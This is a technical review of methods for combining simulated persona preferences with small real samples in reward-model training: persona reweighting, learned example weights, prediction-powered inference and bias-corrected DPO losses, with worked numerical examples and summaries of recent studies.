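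Adding test pairs doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same recipe vary with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a two-point difference takes at least four runs for each number of personas, even with unlimited test data. Each run also needs a freshly drawn set of personas. Otherwise, the effect of an unusually good or bad set of 30 could be mistaken for the effect of having only 30.

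## Can a small real sample correct the mix of personas?

Detecting a two-point gain from extra personas takes thousands of real judgments, but far fewer can show that simulated users as a group answer differently from real ones. Suppose 65% of simulated users prefer the more direct of two answers, but only 60% of real users do. A developer can keep every persona and give some more weight than others until the simulated figure is also 60%. But the developer already knows how real users answer that question, so reweighting is useful only if the same weights also improve predictions on questions no real user has answered.

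### Weights from the population's make-up

The simplest weights use only people's traits, not their answers. Say that 70 of 100 personas are secular and 30 are religious, while real users split evenly. Each persona's weight is its group's share of real users divided by that group's share of personas, so a secular persona gets 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and a religious one gets 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Survey organizations similarly weight respondents by age and region. If they know only the total for each trait, and not for each combination of traits, they adjust the weights for one trait at a time and repeat until all the totals match.

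Importance weights apply the same ratio to any description u of a person:

a(u) = (share of u among real users) / (share of u among simulated users)

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang et al., 2026) gives two conditions under which these weights reproduce the real totals exactly. Each simulated user must answer as the matching real person would, and every type of real person must appear among the simulated users, because otherwise the ratio would divide by zero.

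Simulated users rarely meet the first condition. In the example of the grieving user, suppose that 10% of secular people and 90% of religious people prefer the religious answer, so 50% do overall. The secular personas match the real 10%, but the religious personas pick the religious answer only 70% of the time. Without weights, 28% of all the personas' choices are for the religious answer. Correcting the mix raises this to 40%. The remaining gap of ten points comes from simulator bias, which correcting the mix can't remove.

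A developer could still hide these errors by fitting the persona weights to the observed answers. Giving the religious personas two thirds of the total weight brings the figure to 50%, but the data then describes a population that is two thirds religious, when the real one is half religious. This creates errors on other questions. If 60% of religious people and 30% of secular people prefer longer answers, and the personas simulate this correctly, the fitted weights predict that 50% of the population prefers longer answers, when the true figure is 45%.

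### Three personas and one real answer

Fitting to answers has a more basic problem, which three personas are enough to show. The table gives how often each persona chooses the direct answer and how often it chooses the first answer to a second question.

| | Persona A | Persona B | Persona C | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80% | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Second question | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

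Real users choose the direct answer 60% of the time. Weights of (0, 1, 0) match this rate, since they leave only persona B. Weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8) also match it, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 55 = 60. But on the second question, the first set of weights predicts 50% and the other predicts 74%. Any blend of the two sets also matches the real rate, so that rate fits every prediction from 50% to 74% equally well.

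A real rate for the second question would determine the weights. If that rate were 62%, only the weights (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) would fit both rates. But each independent real rate removes only one degree of freedom. With 1,000 personas, a developer could match hundreds of real rates exactly and still have many possible weightings, which might predict different rates for the next question.

Now suppose that real users choose the direct answer 45% of the time. No weights can match this, because a weighted average can't fall below its lowest value, which here is 55%. Weighting only changes how much existing preferences count, so it can't supply one that the personas lack. The developer would discover this gap because the fit fails, but a gap on a question without real data would go unnoticed.

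Small samples also make the choice of weights less stable. One sensible rule is to pick the most even weights that match the real rate. For a rate of 60%, these are about (0.12, 0.40, 0.48), and they predict 64% on the second question. If the real rate were 65%, equal weights would match it and predict 50%. A rate estimated from 100 people has a standard error of about five points, so ordinary sampling error in the first answer could move the second prediction by 14 points.

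### The SYN-DIGITS program

Fan and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by fitting the weights to many questions at once and penalizing uneven weights. Their simulated users are digital twins, each based on one real person's survey answers. They use n twins and m reference questions for which the real distribution of answers is known, and try to predict the distribution for one further question that no human has answered.

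Each twin first answers all the questions, including the new one. Let Y_ij be twin i's answer to question j, written as a list with a 1 for the option it chose and a 0 for every other option. The predicted distribution of answers is

P̂_j = w_1·Y_1j + … + w_n·Y_nj + π

where w_i is the weight of twin i. The extra term π stands for artificial respondents, one for each answer option, who choose that option on every question. If no twin ever gives five stars, the artificial five-star respondent can supply those answers. All weights are zero or positive, and together they sum to 1.

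The program then finds the weights that minimize

(1/m) · Σ_j D(P_j, P̂_j)² + λ · Σ_i w_i²

Here P_j is the real distribution on question j, and D measures how far the prediction is from it. To compute D, the team compared the running totals of the answer shares from the lowest option to the highest, so predicting four stars instead of five counts as a smaller error than predicting one. The second term grows when a few twins carry most of the weight, and λ sets how strongly to discourage that. The team chose λ using held-out reference questions. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. The team then applied the fitted weights to the twins' answers to the new question to get the prediction.

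In the three-persona example, the developer uses λ to set how far to trust the real rate of 60%. With no artificial respondents and almost no penalty, the program picks the most even weights that fit, and predicts 64% on the second question. With a penalty strong enough that the weights close only half of the gap between 65% and 60%, it predicts 57%, which is a reasonable compromise if the real rate comes from a small sample.

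With the artificial respondents, the program could also match a real rate of 45%, by giving 18% of the weight to one who never chooses the direct answer and the rest to persona C. On a single question, artificial respondents can match any rate without any persona, and the penalty doesn't apply to them. But they would then predict the same rate for every other question, so the personas are needed only when the program has to match a set of reference questions with different answers.

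### How much of the gain came from weighting personas?

The team tested the program on 489 opinion-survey questions with five answer options each and on ratings of 500 films. GPT-4.1-mini played 2,058 twins to simulate the answers for both, and the team predicted each question or film in turn. The table shows the average error on two measures. The share of answers in the wrong place is the fraction that would have to change for the distributions to match, and the distance D also accounts for how far those answers would have to move.

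| Prediction based on | Survey: wrong place | Survey: D | Films: wrong place | Films: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins, equal weights | 33.1% | 0.335 | 38.4% | 0.416 |
| Twins, fitted weights | 27.6% | 0.278 | 30.8% | 0.271 |
| Artificial respondents only | 22.6% | 0.268 | 18.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 17.0% | 0.178 | 17.6% | 0.184 |

The full program cut the error by 46% to 57%, depending on the measure and the dataset. For *Toy Story*, two thirds of the ratings the twins had given were four stars and none were five, although a quarter of real users gave it five. The program recovered the missing five-star ratings.

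Fitted weights on the twins alone did much less, lowering D by 17% on the survey and 35% on the films. In the third row, which uses no twins, the program predicts the average real distribution over the reference questions. That forecast ignores the new question, but it still beat the reweighted twins on three of the four measures in the table. On the films, adding the twins to it moved fewer than 1% of answers into the right place, though it lowered D by a third. Fan and colleagues compare the artificial respondents to the intercept of a regression and the twins to its slopes. The twins seem to help mainly by indicating whether a question will get higher or lower answers than usual.

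The sample of real answers wasn't small, either. Each survey question had at least 1,014 respondents, with a median of about 3,400, and the program could fit to the other 488 questions. The team's theoretical analysis likewise treats the real distributions as known. Leaving out constants and assuming that the new question depends on many reference questions, each a little, the error on it is at most of the order of

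τ + Δ_human + Δ_twin + 1/√(m·s) + 1/√n

where s is the number of times each twin answers each question. The term τ is the error that remains on the reference questions under the best possible weighting of the whole population of twins. The two Δ terms measure how badly a single rule for combining the reference answers predicts the new one, for humans and for twins. Only the last term shrinks as the number of twins grows.

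### Borrowing the pattern instead of the totals

Weights use the spread of simulated users' answers, which simulated users can get right. Fan and colleagues also tried using the relationships between answers. They fitted a regression that predicts each twin's rating of one film from its ratings of 249 others, then applied the same coefficients to real people's ratings of those 249 films. The resulting predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with people's actual ratings of the held-out film, compared with 0.35 for the twins' own answers and 0.41 for the language model when its prompt included the same real ratings.

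On a second dataset, they compared 13 ways of building twins. A fine-tuned model's predictions were the worst before this correction, with a correlation of 0.06, and the best after it, at 0.30. So simulated users who are poor copies of individuals can still show which answers go together. User-conditioned reward models depend on these patterns, so this result is more encouraging for them than any result from weighting.

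The method works far less well for people who have given no answers. For them, the team predicted ratings by combining those of other real people in the way that best reproduced each person's twin. This raised the correlation for film ratings from 0.03 to 0.08.

### What uneven weights cost

The more a few personas dominate, the fewer the rest effectively contribute. Survey statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

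(w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²)

Equal weights give n. In the three-persona example, weights of (0, 1, 0) give 1, weights of (0.2, 0, 0.8) give 1.47, and the most even weights that fit give 2.47. If 50 of 1,000 personas carry half of the total weight, the set is equivalent to about 190 equally weighted personas.

That loss may hardly matter for a pooled reward model. At the earlier example's error correlation of 0.2, 190 personas are equivalent to 4.90 independent ones, compared with 4.98 for all 1,000. The loss matters more for a user-conditioned model, which barely trains on the preference pattern of a persona with almost no weight. Uneven weights could make the total vote more accurate but leave the model with fewer kinds of user to learn from.

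### Reweighting personas in economic games

A developer may also hope to fit weights in one setting and use them in another. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three families of games that people had played for money. In public-goods games, players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips whose values differ from player to player. In money-request games, players ask for a sum and earn a bonus if their request meets a condition relative to the other player's, such as being exactly one lower. The team fitted weights to games with one set of rules and tested them on other people playing under new rules.

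The researchers took general-purpose personas from three libraries. One contains synthetic Americans, and the other two contain descriptions based on real respondents to an election survey and a large psychological survey. They divided the outcomes of the earlier games into four ranges, then weighted each simulated outcome by the share of human outcomes in its range divided by the share of simulated outcomes in that range. If 40% of human outcomes but only 20% of simulated ones fell in a range, each simulated outcome there would count about double. They kept every weight between 0.25 and 4, and the effective sample size at or above half the number of outcomes.

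The table shows the range of errors across the three libraries. Each error is the average distance simulated outcomes would have to move to match the human ones, on a scale where 1 is, for example, the gap between the smallest and largest permitted request.

| Games | Equal weights | Reweighted | Purpose-built profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 0.227–0.273 | 0.227–0.265 | 0.149 |
| Bargaining | 0.308–0.333 | 0.269–0.321 | 0.167 |
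| Money request | 0.127–0.165 | 0.089–0.107 | 0.067 |

Reweighting cut the error by 25% to 35% in the money-request games and by 4% to 13% in bargaining, though the bargaining reduction could be chance. In the public-goods games the error barely changed, and one library didn't improve at all. Weights carry over only if the simulation's errors are the same under the new rules as under the old ones, and they may not have been in the public-goods games. The limits on the weights could also have kept the correction too small.

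The purpose-built profiles did better than every reweighted library. To make them, Na and colleagues had a language model score real participants in the earlier games on traits from the behavioral literature and cite the actions that supported each score. They then searched for the traits that made simulated games most like human ones. One trait was enough in each family of games. For public goods, it was how sharply a person cuts contributions after others behave badly, and for bargaining, it was the tendency to propose large packages of chips. Profiles with every available trait were no better, and in bargaining they were clearly worse.

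A developer with some real data might therefore gain more by using it to decide what the personas should describe than by reweighting existing personas. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the profiles and the libraries describe different groups of people, and only the profiles came from people who had played the same kind of game. The profiles were also specific to their games. Public-goods simulations were clearly worse when the language model was given the profile built from money requests than when it was given no description.

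In the money-request games, simulations with the best profile matched human requests more closely than those with no profile when requests were pooled over many payoff schemes with the same bonus rule. But when each payoff scheme was compared separately, the simulations with no profile matched more closely. A reward model could fail in the same way if the right overall share of its personas liked short answers but wanted them for the wrong prompts.

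### Building the match into the personas or the simulator

A developer can also select personas in proportion to their weights, so that the set matches the population without later weighting. Na and colleagues describe earlier work of this kind by Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who learn how often to draw each persona description and each example response so that the simulated answers resemble a target population's. Like weighting, selection is limited to the personas in the pool. The result also depends on which features the developer matches. In the public-goods games, the election-survey personas did no better than simulation without personas, even though they came from real respondents.

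Another option is to keep the personas unchanged and use data about whole populations to retrain the language model that plays them. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Its model, macro2mind, takes news and recent prices as input. It names groups of traders, predicts how each will react to the news and to the other groups, and combines the reactions into a forecast of the next price. Training reinforces the more accurate forecasts and concentrates on markets where naming the right groups would have improved the forecast most.

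Many combinations of groups could produce the same price, just as many could produce the 60% in the three-persona example. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the model on individuals. On PRISM, it predicted people's preferences with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 62.4% for the same model before training. The untrained model reached 63.6% when shown examples from the user's history. Personalized reward models trained on PRISM reached between 66.2% and 69.5% in the same comparison. Market data alone did not help, since a version trained to forecast prices without reasoning about groups fell to 53.9%.

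The trained model produced much more useful data than the original language model did. Zhao and colleagues had the trained model write new questions for 600 survey participants and answer them as each participant would, then fine-tuned a second model, again a simulator of survey answers, on this data. The second model's accuracy on real questions from 100 other people rose from 44.5% to 60.0%. With data from the original model, it reached only 46.8%. Both generators received the personas and the real distribution of the 600 participants' answers, so neither worked from market prices alone. Still, the 13-point gap between them suggests that a better simulator can add something that a larger set of personas would not.

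### From persona weights to a reward model

None of these studies trained a reward model on reweighted personas or on data from the improved simulators. The step itself is simple. Each persona's weight multiplies its part of the usual loss:

L = − Σ_i w_i · Σ_k log σ( r(x_k, y_k⁺) − r(x_k, y_k⁻) )

where k runs over the pairs that persona i labelled. (Developers can also weight single training examples, which allows a persona to count for more on some topics than on others.)

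With a pooled reward model, the benefit of reweighting depends on how evenly preferences are split. Lowering the share who prefer the direct answer from 65% to 60% reduces the ideal score difference from 0.62 to 0.41, but the model still ranks the direct answer first for everyone, so pairwise accuracy doesn't change. Weights change the ranking only when they move a share across 50%, so they matter most on closely split pairs. Those are also the pairs where a small real sample is least likely to show which answer the majority prefers.

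The artificial respondents, which accounted for much of the gain in SYN-DIGITS, can't be applied to preference pairs without changes. Always giving five stars is a recognizable habit, but the order of two responses is arbitrary, so a reward model can't learn a preference from someone who always picks the first. A developer would have to define the options by something meaningful, such as which response is longer or more direct, and would then be adding a new preference by hand.

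Fitting the weights also requires real vote shares, which are available for the shared prompts in Community Alignment but mostly not in PRISM. With ten votes on a prompt, the share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. That is too noisy to use for a single prompt, but may be enough over hundreds of them. A developer could fit persona weights on some of these prompts, train one reward model with the weights and one without, and compare the two on other prompts and other people.

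## How should real preferences be combined with synthetic ones in training?

Reweighting personas uses real people's answers only to decide how much each simulated user counts. A developer with a few thousand real preference pairs can also use them in the training itself, in one of four ways:

- mix the real pairs into the synthetic data
- train on the synthetic data first, then fine-tune on the real pairs
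- use the real pairs to learn a weight for every synthetic example
- use the real pairs to estimate the error in the synthetic labels, then subtract it

Estimates from a few real people are noisy, while estimates from many simulated users are precise but biased. The best method depends on whether the noise or the bias is larger.

### What a biased simulation is worth

Take a question on which real people split evenly between a direct and a gentle answer. A share estimated from 100 people has a sampling variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. Suppose a developer also has so many simulated users that their sampling error is negligible, but their share is off by b = 0.10. If the simulated share gets weight α and the real share gets 1 − α, the expected squared error is

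α²·b² + (1 − α)²·v

where v is the variance of the real share. The best weight is α = v / (v + b²), which comes to 0.2. It lowers the squared error from 0.0025 to 0.0020, a cut of 20%, which is what 25 more real people would have achieved.

| Real people | Best weight on simulated users | Cut in squared error | Equivalent number of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 50% | 50 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 20% | 125 |
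| 400 | 0.06 | 6% | 425 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 2% | 1,025 |

The simulation is worth 25 people in every row. In general, it is worth p(1 − p)/b² people, where p is the real share and b is the simulation's bias. Halving the bias to 0.05 makes the simulation worth 100 people, and reducing it to 0.02 makes it worth 625.

With 100 real people, giving the simulation a weight above 0.4 produces a larger error than ignoring it. Pooling those 100 people with 1,000 simulated users and counting everyone equally gives the simulation a weight of 0.91, which more than triples the squared error.

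The developer has to estimate the bias from real data, though. With 100 people, the gap between the real and simulated shares has a standard error of 0.05. An observed gap of 0.10 could easily come from a true bias of 0.02 or 0.18, and the best weight on the simulated share is 0.86 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. Combining many questions gives a better estimate of the typical bias. If the squared gap averages 0.0125 over several hundred questions, sampling error accounts for 0.0025 of it, and the remaining 0.01 is an estimate of the typical squared bias.

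Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, studied the same trade-off for whole models. Surrogate data is any cheaper stand-in for the real thing, and they trained on

L = (1 − α) · (average loss on real examples) + α · (average loss on surrogate examples)

One test used film reviews from IMDb as the real data and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes as the surrogate data. Training on both with a well-chosen weight α beat training on either source alone, but adding surrogate data without weighting could make the model worse.

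They also proposed a scaling law for the error that remains above the lowest possible error:

excess error ≈ α²·S_∞ + [ α²·(S_m − S_∞)^(1/β) + (1 − α)²·R_n^(1/β) ]^β

Here R_n is the excess error after training on n real examples alone, S_m is the excess error after training on m surrogate examples alone, and S_∞ is the excess error that would remain with unlimited surrogate data. The exponent β sets how fast errors fall as data grows. With β = 1, the law has the same form as the formula for a single question. A developer can train a few models on each source separately, fit the two curves, and predict the best mixture without training a model on every mixture. The law fitted text, image and medical data reasonably well, but Jain and colleagues did not test it on preferences.

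In one simulation, giving a small weight to surrogate data lowered the error even though the surrogate coefficients were at right angles to the real ones, meaning the two datasets were unrelated. This happened because pulling noisy estimates toward almost any fixed point makes them steadier, an effect known as Stein's paradox. So if a reward model improves when a developer adds personas, the improvement doesn't by itself show that the personas resemble real users.

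Jain and colleagues found that a validation set of real examples is enough to choose α. In their film-review experiment, they reserved 10,000 reviews for validation, a lot more real data than many developers would have.

### Mixing and fine-tuning

Mixing the two is the simplest method and has been common for years. *West-of-N* (2024), for example, describes training a reward model on human labels and labels that an earlier preference model assigned to new responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* involves people more, using human judgments to guide the language models that label most of its 40 million pairs.

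In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) tested how well plain mixing works with current synthetic labels. Arena, one of the team's affiliations, released the human data, which consisted of 155,577 preference pairs from visitors to its website. For the synthetic labels, the team had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better response in each pair. Its choices matched the human label 68% of the time.

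They then trained a small reward model on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 different pairs labelled by Gemini, or on both. When all examples were weighted equally, training on the human pairs alone gave the lowest loss on held-out human preferences, even though adding the Gemini pairs more than tripled the amount of data.

Fine-tuning on real pairs after synthetic training can correct what the model learned from simulated users. For a single share, this is equivalent to weighting the two sources. If the model starts at the simulated 60%, the real sample indicates 50%, and training stops four fifths of the way there, the result is 52%, the same as with a weight of 0.2 on the simulation. But a reward model has many parameters, and real pairs mostly change those that matter for similar prompts. A thousand real pairs about recipes and travel could leave the scores for the grieving user's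 two answers almost unchanged from synthetic training.

Driss and colleagues analyzed this in a simplified linear model, where labels on half of the synthetic examples contain a systematic error. Fine-tuning on n′ real examples leaves, on average, at least a fraction

( λ / (λ + n′) )²

of the squared error from synthetic training. Here λ is the combined strength of many weak, irrelevant features, which let the model fit the real examples without correcting its underlying mistake. With λ = 100 and 100 real examples, at least a quarter of the error remains.

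Developers can also fine-tune the simulator instead of the reward model. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a study that fine-tuned two open models on about 2.9 million survey responses from over 400,000 participants. Their prediction errors on new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's. This substantial gain required far more real data than the small samples considered here.

### Learning a weight for every example

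Driss and colleagues' own method, dataweighting, uses real pairs to decide how much each training example counts. The real pairs form a target set, and the goal is to find weights such that a model trained on the weighted data does well on it. All weights start at 1, and the procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the reward model for a stretch with the current weights.
2. Measure its loss on the target set.
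3. Compute how that loss would have changed if each example had counted slightly more, then adjust the weights accordingly.

The quantity in the third step is the metagradient, the derivative of the target loss with respect to the weights, taken through the training process itself. If g_i is its value for example i, the update is

w_i ← max( 0, w_i − η·g_i )

where η sets the step size. An example that makes the model worse on the target set has a positive g_i and loses weight. Exact metagradients are expensive, so the team usually computed them over 5–10% of a training run at a time. A cheaper shortcut that looks ahead only a single training step did much worse.

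A separate weight for each of 155,000 examples is a lot to learn from a few thousand real pairs, and it provides no weights for new data. The team therefore also tried computing weights from features of the example:

w_i = log( 1 + exp( a·φ_i + c ) )

The features φ_i are embeddings of the prompt and the two responses, 4,608 numbers in all, so the rule has 4,609 parameters however large the dataset is. The rule did about as well as individual weights. The team learned it with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. It beat equal weights both when applied unchanged to models of up to 7 billion parameters and when applied unchanged to new training pairs. For synthetic preference data, a developer could add the persona's description to the features. The rule might then give simulated retirees a high weight on travel questions and a low one on religion.

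The two target sets were Expert, which contained 3,000 Arena pairs with sophisticated, specialized prompts, and STEM, which contained 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code. On STEM, training on all the human Arena data with equal weights gave a test loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 expected from random guessing. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.557.

Learned weights also made synthetic labels more useful. With Expert as the target, the model trained on Gemini's labels alone came much closer to the one trained on human labels, and the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 Gemini pairs now had the lowest loss of all. Synthetic labels had not helped in a plain mixture, where training could not give the bad ones less weight. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the Expert test set has only 547 pairs and the team saw signs of overfitting in this experiment.

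Target pairs can also be used directly for training. Driss and colleagues compared this with using them to learn weights for STEM, starting from 33,000 human Arena pairs. For each budget of STEM pairs, from about 1,700 to 6,796, they tried training on all of them, learning weights from all of them, and learning weights from 250 while training on the rest. The third option had the lowest test loss at every budget. They present this as a win over fine-tuning, but the comparison they report includes the STEM pairs in ordinary training instead of using them in a separate second stage. The experiment also used no synthetic labels. Still, it suggests that a few hundred real pairs may be enough to learn weights, and that a developer should train on most of the others.

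None of these experiments had personas or simulated users. Gemini judged every pair by the same general criteria of helpfulness, accuracy and detail. The targets were expert preferences, which in STEM often meant the mathematically correct answer. With such targets, a mislabeled pair is a bad example for everyone, so its weight should be lowered. When users disagree, a label that is wrong for most people in the target set may be right for a minority, but dataweighting will still lower its weight.

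Like persona weights, these weights can make a label count for less but can't reverse it. The team's linear analysis found that the ideal selection of examples completely removes the synthetic labels' error as the amount of data grows, but this relies on half of the labels being correct. If one language model plays every persona and picks the secular answer for all of them, there are no correct labels to select.

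The weights can be chosen to optimize any differentiable target, not just the average loss, which could be useful when users' preferences differ. Driss and colleagues chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots in the same order as people do. This raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.54 to 0.63, whereas training directly on the ranking lowered it to 0.33. A developer could similarly choose weights that lower the loss for the worst-served users.

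### Estimating the error and subtracting it

Prediction-powered inference instead measures the simulator's error on real people. Suppose 65% of 10,000 simulated users prefer the direct answer. The developer then asks 100 real people and has the language model simulate each of them. If 58% of the real people and 66% of their simulated versions prefer the direct answer, the simulator overestimates by eight points, so the corrected estimate is 65 − 8 = 57%.

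In general, let y be a real person's answer and ŷ the answer that the simulator gives for the same person. Then

estimate = λ · (average of ŷ over the N people without real answers) + (average of y − λ·ŷ over the n people with real answers)

The number λ sets how much the simulation counts. At λ = 0, the estimate is the average of the real answers, and at λ = 1 it uses the simulation fully. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however biased the simulator is, because the same bias enters both terms and cancels. This assumes that the n real people are a random sample of the population.

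Skipping the correction can produce confidence intervals that miss the true value. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with treating predictions as if they were real data, and the uncorrected intervals missed the true value in every application.

The corrected estimate still has to be less noisy than the average of the real answers, or the simulation is no use. When the two groups are separate, its variance is

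λ²·Var(ŷ)/N + Var(y − λ·ŷ)/n

With a very large N and the best λ, the variance is (1 − ρ²)·Var(y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. At ρ = 0.35, 100 real answers combined with simulated ones give about the same precision as 114 real answers alone. If y and ŷ have equal variance, using λ = 1 helps only when ρ is above 0.5, and at ρ = 0.35 it raises the variance by 30%.

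If the simulation gets a fixed weight, its value depends on how close its average is to the real one. Subtracting the error removes any constant bias, but it helps only if the simulator can predict which people prefer the direct answer. In the earlier example, the fixed-weight simulation was worth 25 real people however many there were, while subtraction with a correlation of 0.35 is equivalent to having 14% more real people. Subtraction would therefore be the better choice above about 180 real people.

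The developer also has to estimate the best λ from the real answers, which can make the combined estimate worse than using real answers alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, avoiding this requires a correlation between real and synthetic answers of at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people who gave real answers. That minimum is 0.10 with 100 people and 0.32 with 12.

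In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested the method on three survey questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. They used 100 real answers per question and simulated the rest in four ways. For the persona version, a language model turned each person's past answers into a description. The table shows averages over the three questions.

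| How the team simulated people | Error, simulation only | Error, corrected with best λ | Gain in effective sample, best λ | Gain, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | −37% |
| Fine-tuned on another survey dataset | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.6% | −43% |
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | −32% |
| Prompted with personas | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% | −36% |

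(Two of the published averages for the best λ don't match the figures for individual questions, so the fourth column uses the latter.)

Nearly all of the drop in error from 51% to 5% comes from having 100 real answers. Adding the personas made those answers about as informative as 107 real answers alone. Still, personas gave the largest gain of the four, even though their uncorrected error was higher than that of the model fine-tuned on earlier waves. This would be expected if personas were better at capturing differences between people than at getting the average right.

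Krsteski and colleagues also varied how they split real answers between fine-tuning the simulator and making the correction, and they recommend using most of them for the correction. That advice is for estimating a population average. A reward model has to predict preferences on prompts that no real person has judged, so the best split could be different.

### Correcting the training loss

The same idea carries over to training by replacing answers with losses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, did this for DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. In simplified notation, the corrected loss is

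L = (average of ℓ(AI label) over the N AI-labelled pairs) + (average of u · [ ℓ(human label) − ℓ(AI label) ] over the n human-labelled pairs)

where ℓ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with the given label. The language model also has to label the human-labelled pairs. If it agrees with the person, the bracket is zero. The factor u corrects for the human-labelled responses coming from a different source, and is 1 if both sets of responses come from the same one.

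This correction can reverse a preference, unlike a weight. Suppose that simulated users pick the direct answer 65% of the time in both sets, and real users pick it 45% of the time. The corrected loss is lowest when the reward model predicts 65 + 45 − 65 = 45%, so the model ranks the gentle answer first. In the earlier example with three personas, no weights could bring the direct answer's share below 55%.

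In Xia and colleagues' theory, the part of the error that comes from having few human labels is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree and n is the number of human labels. Gemini disagreed with Arena users on 32% of pairs. At that rate, if the constants are similar, the correction would need about a third as many human labels as training on human labels alone.

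To test the method, the team randomly flipped 40% of the labels in datasets with known labels to imitate AI feedback, and restored the true label for 20% of the pairs. When trained to write positive film reviews, the model beat its starting version 83.9% of the time after ordinary training on the mixture, 93.3% with the correction, and 96.1% when all labels were true.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Random flips are an easy kind of error because the true preference still gets 60% of the labels, whereas a simulator with a consistent bias can put the wrong answer first every time. The "human" labels for this task came from GPT-4o-mini. The team also didn't train a model on only the 20% of pairs with true labels, so we can't tell how much the other 80% contributed.

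Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, applied a nearly identical correction to image generators, and report that it matched training on fully human-labelled data. Their analysis also reveals a danger. The corrected loss is equivalent to ordinary training in which each human-labelled pair gets the artificial label

ŷ + ((n + N)/n) · (y − ŷ)

With 1,000 human labels among 10,000 pairs, the multiplier is 10. If the AI label is 1 and the person disagrees (y = 0), the artificial label is 1 − 10 = −9. When many people judge similar pairs, these extreme values average out to a sensible share. But if the model can memorize single pairs, it can lower the loss without limit by becoming ever more certain of that one person's choice. The loss is unbiased for any given model, but training selects for low loss, so it may favor a model that has memorized pairs in this way. Capping the scores,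 or stopping training early based on other real pairs, should reduce the risk.

A correction can also fail because the real pairs cover different topics from the synthetic ones. Suppose a simulator overstates people's liking for long answers by ten points on coding prompts, and understates it by ten on personal ones. In a real sample with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the simulator looks unbiased. If 80% of the training prompts are personal, it is off by six points. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, address this by estimating human preferences and the judge's deviation from them together:

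P(human prefers A) = σ( X·θ ), P(judge prefers A) = σ( X·θ + W·a )

X describes how responses A and B differ, θ represents human preferences, W describes the features that the judge may misjudge, and a measures how much it misjudges them. If the longer response is also the more accurate one in every pair, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the judge likes length more than people do. The team therefore selects pairs that separate such features. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 language-model judges, this selection method lowered their estimate of the resulting chatbot's shortfall by 29% compared with one that ignores the problem, and it improved predictions of held-out human preferences. The advantage can disappear if W omits the features that the judge misjudges. Simulated users could replace the judge, with a separate a for each type of persona, but the team did not try this.

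### Who is in the real set?

All four methods pull the reward model toward the preferences of the people who supplied the real data. In the running example, 10% of secular people and 90% of religious people prefer the religious answer, and the true overall share is 50%. If 70 of the 100 people in the real set are secular, the expected share in that set is 34%. A simulation that correctly produced 50% would then look 16 points too high, and the correction would introduce an error.

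A developer who knows each person's religion can weight the real sample to match the population. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, making the estimates from these 100 people about as precise as those from 84 equally weighted people. It works only for traits the developer has recorded and groups with at least one member in the sample.

Dataweighting could work especially badly for a group with no real members in the target set. The procedure lowers the weights of simulated users who share that group's tastes, possibly to zero, unless they improve predictions for the people who are in the set. A developer who writes 1,000 personas to cover unusual preferences might lose that coverage by tuning the weights to 100 fairly typical people.

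The available real preference datasets are far from random samples. PRISM's crowdworkers lean white, Western and educated. Arena's labels come from people who chose to visit its website, and its Expert set draws on the roughly 5.5% of its data with the most sophisticated prompts. Many of the STEM labels in Driss and colleagues' experiments come from hired annotators with a relevant degree or experience in software engineering. These annotators are reasonable judges of code, but there is no reason for their preferences to determine how a chatbot comforts bereaved people.

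The number of people again matters more than the number of pairs, because one person's choices are correlated. Developers should therefore limit how much any one person contributes to the target set, or average the loss for each user before averaging over users. Otherwise, a few people who contribute many pairs could determine the weights for everyone.

### Keeping some people for testing

Real pairs that have been used to choose weights or corrections no longer provide a fair test of the model. In some of their runs, Driss and colleagues found that the loss on the target set kept falling while the loss on the test set fell for a few steps and then began to rise. They kept the two sets separate and used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop, though a set that small can only guide rough decisions.

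For pluralistic preferences, developers should split the data by person. If the same people appear in the target and test sets, good results may only mean that the weights suit those people. The split also has to cover the synthetic data, because a persona based on a test user's survey answers, or a simulator fine-tuned on their choices, leaks information about that user. The PERSONA testbed's prompts come from PRISM, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other should also remove the shared prompts from training.

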